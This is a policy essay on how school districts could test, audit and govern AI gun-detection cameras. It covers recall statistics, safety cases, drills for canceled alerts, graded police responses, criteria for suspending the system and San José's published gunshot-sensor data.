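Recall is easier to measure because testers can stage as many appearances of a gun as they need. A detector with 95% recall would find 59 guns out of 59 less than 5% of the time:

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

Detecting all 59 guns in a test is good evidence that a system's recall is above 95%. With 58 guns, a system with 95% recall would have a 0.051 probability of detecting them all, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

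A standard that requires a perfect score would reject many good products. A detector that finds 99% of guns has only a 55% chance of finding 59 in a row. A longer test could allow some misses and still provide equally strong evidence.

| Trials | Misses allowed | Chance that a detector with 99% recall passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

At five minutes each, 181 trials would take about 15 hours. Testers could run them with replica guns on a weekend, when no students are around, after telling the police. The testing would cost little compared with a contract worth millions of dollars.

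The result applies only to the conditions tested. Fifty-nine walks past one camera with a rifle are weak evidence about pistols or other cameras. A district that wanted to prove 95% recall separately for rifles outdoors, pistols outdoors, pistols in hallways and partly covered pistols would need four tests. None of them would measure recall for a gun that stays hidden.

Tests should include the company's reviewers, without telling them which images are tests, because a gun they dismiss is missed just as much as one the software overlooks. School staff would have to intercept the test alerts before they reached the police.

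### The school's own cameras and everyday objects

Detectors can do much worse on unfamiliar cameras, so a district needs test results from its own cameras, including those above sunny doorways and at the ends of dim hallways. Testers should choose cameras at random from the ones the district plans to use, because a vendor could otherwise pick those with the clearest view.

Testing should also include objects from the school, such as the color guard's wooden rifles, the drills in the shop classroom and the props for the spring play. Students should hold these objects as they normally would, since a pose can contribute to a false detection, and repeat the tests at different times of day and in different clothes.

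Tests with staged objects are good for finding faults but can't show that false alerts are rare. If the system ignored all 300 objects in a test, its error rate for such objects could still be 1%. At that rate, if students carried 1,000 similar objects past the cameras each day, the system would raise ten false alerts a day.

A silent trial would add evidence from ordinary school days. The software would run on all the cameras for a term, but alerts would go only to the district's safety office, which would call the police if it confirmed a gun. The main costs are the license and the reviewers' time. The trial would take away little protection, because a school still deciding whether to buy the system doesn't have camera alerts yet.

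### A safety case for the whole chain

In industries such as rail and nuclear power, operators often have to present a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For a gun detector, the main claim might be that this version of the software, on these cameras and with these procedures, will cause fewer than one mistaken dispatch a year and report at least 95% of the guns clearly visible on camera. The district would then have to support a narrower claim for each stage.

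| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Main cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | The software covers the entrances and rooms that the district says it covers | A coverage map that an auditor checks on site | Staff time, and perhaps better cameras |
| Detector | It finds at least 95% of visible guns | Staged tests with replicas | About 15 hours for each type of scene |
| Company reviewers | They rarely approve harmless objects or dismiss guns | Images with known answers, mixed into normal work | A few extra images per shift |
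| School reviewers | Someone qualified answers whenever the system is running | Unannounced test alerts, including evenings | Up to two minutes per alert, plus salaries |
| Cancellation | It reaches everyone who received the alert | Drills and message records | None in a real emergency |
| Dispatch | No officer leaves for a canceled alert | Alert logs matched with police records | Seconds, or up to an agreed limit |
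| Officers | They know the source of the report and any doubts about it | Radio recordings and body-camera video | A few words over the radio |

The test has to follow the same alerts from the camera to the dispatcher, because good results at each stage do not guarantee a good result overall. If company reviewers approved 4% of false detections and school reviewers approved 1% of those they received, only 0.04% would get past both. But that calculation is valid only if the 1% was measured on images the company had already approved. Testing each group on ordinary images would make the combination look safer than it is, because an image that fools one reviewer is more likely to fool another.

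The assessor should not depend on the vendor for payment or access. The dispute over Evolv's stadium test shows the danger of letting a company help design a test and then advertise it as independent. The district should publish the safety case before the school board votes, leaving out details such as its cameras' exact blind spots.

### Drills with canceled alerts

Schools usually practice for a real attacker, but the procedure at Kenwood failed after officials decided there was no attacker. A drill for that situation could start with a test alert that the safety office cancels two minutes later. Observers would record when each recipient noticed the cancellation, including people who had enlarged the picture on their phones.

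In a harder version of the drill, a principal would send a screenshot to the school resource officer ten minutes after the cancellation, and the officer would pass it to the precinct. The drill would succeed if someone there discovered the cancellation before assigning a car. Supervisors would have to make sure that no officers set out, because sending armed police to a school could cause the harm the drill was meant to prevent.

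One successful drill proves very little. If all 165 schools in Baltimore County ran one without a failure, the district could conclude that fewer than about 1.8% of such reports would get through:

3 ÷ 165 = 1.8%

Real cancellations provide more evidence at almost no cost. If the district checked 1,000 of them against police records and found that none had led to a police response, the failure rate would probably be below 0.3%. At a rate near 0.3%, 1,000 cancellations a year could still lead to three mistaken dispatches.

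### Matching the police response to the evidence

A district can choose responses between doing nothing and sending several officers with guns drawn. The table shows one possible arrangement, which the district, police and the dispatch center would have to agree on in advance.

| What people know | First response |
|---|---|
| Someone has heard shots, or a witness or live camera shows a person threatening others with a gun | Full emergency response and lockdown |
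| A school reviewer has confirmed a gun, but there are no shots or signs of an attack | Lock doors and send police with the clip, the person's description and the source of the report |
| The object is unclear | Lock outside doors, check other cameras and call the school office |
| Reviewers have canceled the alert | No police response; log the cancellation |

If nobody can tell within a minute or so whether an unclear image shows a gun, a resource officer or patrol officer could go to the school with instructions to observe from a distance. The dispatcher might say, "A camera flagged a possible gun. Reviewers aren't sure. We have no reports of shots and no witnesses."

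Officers could also look at the clip before approaching. If the officers who later doubted the Kenwood image had seen it while still in their cars, they might have walked over and talked to the boys. If officers have to confront someone, they can give instructions from behind cover and keep their guns in the low ready position until they see a threat.

The students' calm behavior was an important safeguard at Kenwood. According to Simpson's account of the complaint, an officer told them he appreciated their "being cool about it" and said it made things easier for the police. A 16-year-old who panics or reaches for a phone should be in no more danger than one who keeps still. If officers start farther away, they have time to find out why a student moved.

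If the person really has a gun and is about to fire, an officer who waits behind a patrol car may arrive too late to stop the first shot. Any report of shooting should therefore move the response to the highest level immediately. Without shots or a witness, the object is much more likely to be harmless, and a minute's delay is easier to justify.

### When to suspend the system

Oakland, California, reviews its police technology every year. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* for April (2026) lists annual reports on several products, including ShotSpotter's gunshot sensors. The commission can recommend that the police stop using a technology or change the policy for it. A school board could adopt the same process, but a yearly review is too slow for a fault that could send officers to another student within a week.

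Some events should trigger an immediate suspension of police notifications. The clearest case is a police response to a canceled alert, because it means the district's main protection against the company's mistakes has failed. A canceled alert that gets through during a drill should also count. The district would resume notifications only after an outside assessor confirmed that the repair worked.

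Other triggers depend on counts. Suppose a district accepts an average of one mistaken dispatch a year. A system that met that standard would still, by chance, produce two or more in about 26% of years, and four or more in about 2%. Two in a year would justify an investigation, and four would be strong evidence that the system no longer met the standard. The board should choose these numbers before it buys the system, when nobody is trying to explain away a particular incident.

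A district can suspend notifications and leave the cameras on. The software could go back to a silent trial, in which only the safety office receives alerts and staff call the police if they can see a gun. The district would lose some speed in a real attack but keep most of the benefit of detection. If the system misses too many guns, suspension is a poor remedy, and the district should tell staff not to rely on the system while the vendor fixes the fault.

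### San José's published results for gunshot sensors

San José, California, has shown that a public agency can publish this kind of information. In February 2023 it began testing Flock Safety gunshot sensors. The system recorded a gunshot only if at least three sensors met the confidence threshold, and police staff then listened to the recordings. The city's *Annual Data Usage Report for Gunshot Detection Technology* (2024) gives the results before and after the city had the system recalibrated and the threshold raised from 85% to 90%.

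| Result | February 25 to July 7, 2023 | July 8 to December 31, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a gunshot | 42 | 9 |
| Gunshot that nobody else had reported | 61 | 111 |
| Gunshot that police also learned of another way | 6 | 4 |
| Staff could not tell | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 129 | 141 |

The share of false alarms fell from 33% to 6%. Confirmed gunshots rose from about 3.5 to 4.5 a week, although a higher threshold alone should have reduced them. The recalibration may have improved the system in other ways, or there may have been more gunfire in the second period. The first period also included the Fourth of July, when fireworks could have caused extra false alarms.

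Publishing the counts lets outsiders check the percentages. The city wrote that accuracy rose from "less than 50%" to about 80%, including gunshots that police had learned of in other ways. Its own counts give 52% for the first period on that basis:

(61 + 6) ÷ 129 = 52%

Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024) gave 50% because it left out the six duplicates. The differences are small here, but a vendor that published only a percentage could hide a much larger difference.

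The city did not calculate how many gunshots the system missed, though it acknowledged that the sensors had failed to detect a shot directly beneath one of them. Police staff judged their own department's system, so an independent review of a sample of the recordings would have made the results more convincing. Still, Wired found in 2024 that San José appeared to be the only city that required its police to disclose this kind of accuracy data.

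Before buying AI, San José also asks how the vendor tested the product and whether the vendor "or an independent party" has published a validation report covering accuracy and discrimination. Under the wording of the form, published in the City of San José's *AI Reviews & Inventory*, a company can answer with its own study. The city approved one translation system even though the entry on the best operating conditions was "No specific documentation provided". That may be reasonable for translating service requests, but a school district should not accept that answer about a product whose alerts can lead to an armed police response.

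A school district should report more than San José does. It should publish the number of false alerts, police contacts and student searches, as Baltimore Beat's essay proposes. It should also publish how many canceled alerts still reached police, how many students officers handcuffed, and the time between each alert, its cancellation and any police arrival. Staff already review every forwarded alert. If recording the outcome took one minute, a district with 1,000 to 4,500 alerts a year would spend 17 to 75 hours a year on it.

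Privacy and security justify withholding some details. A report of one handcuffed student at a named school could identify the student, and a map of unmonitored hallways could help an attacker. District-wide totals would pose neither risk. But Maryland law protects the information the state collected for its weapons study, and the Maryland Center for School Safety leaves details about individual schools and districts out of its published reports. Parents in Baltimore County therefore can't rely on the state's study for their district's error rate. The school board could require the district to publish that rate.
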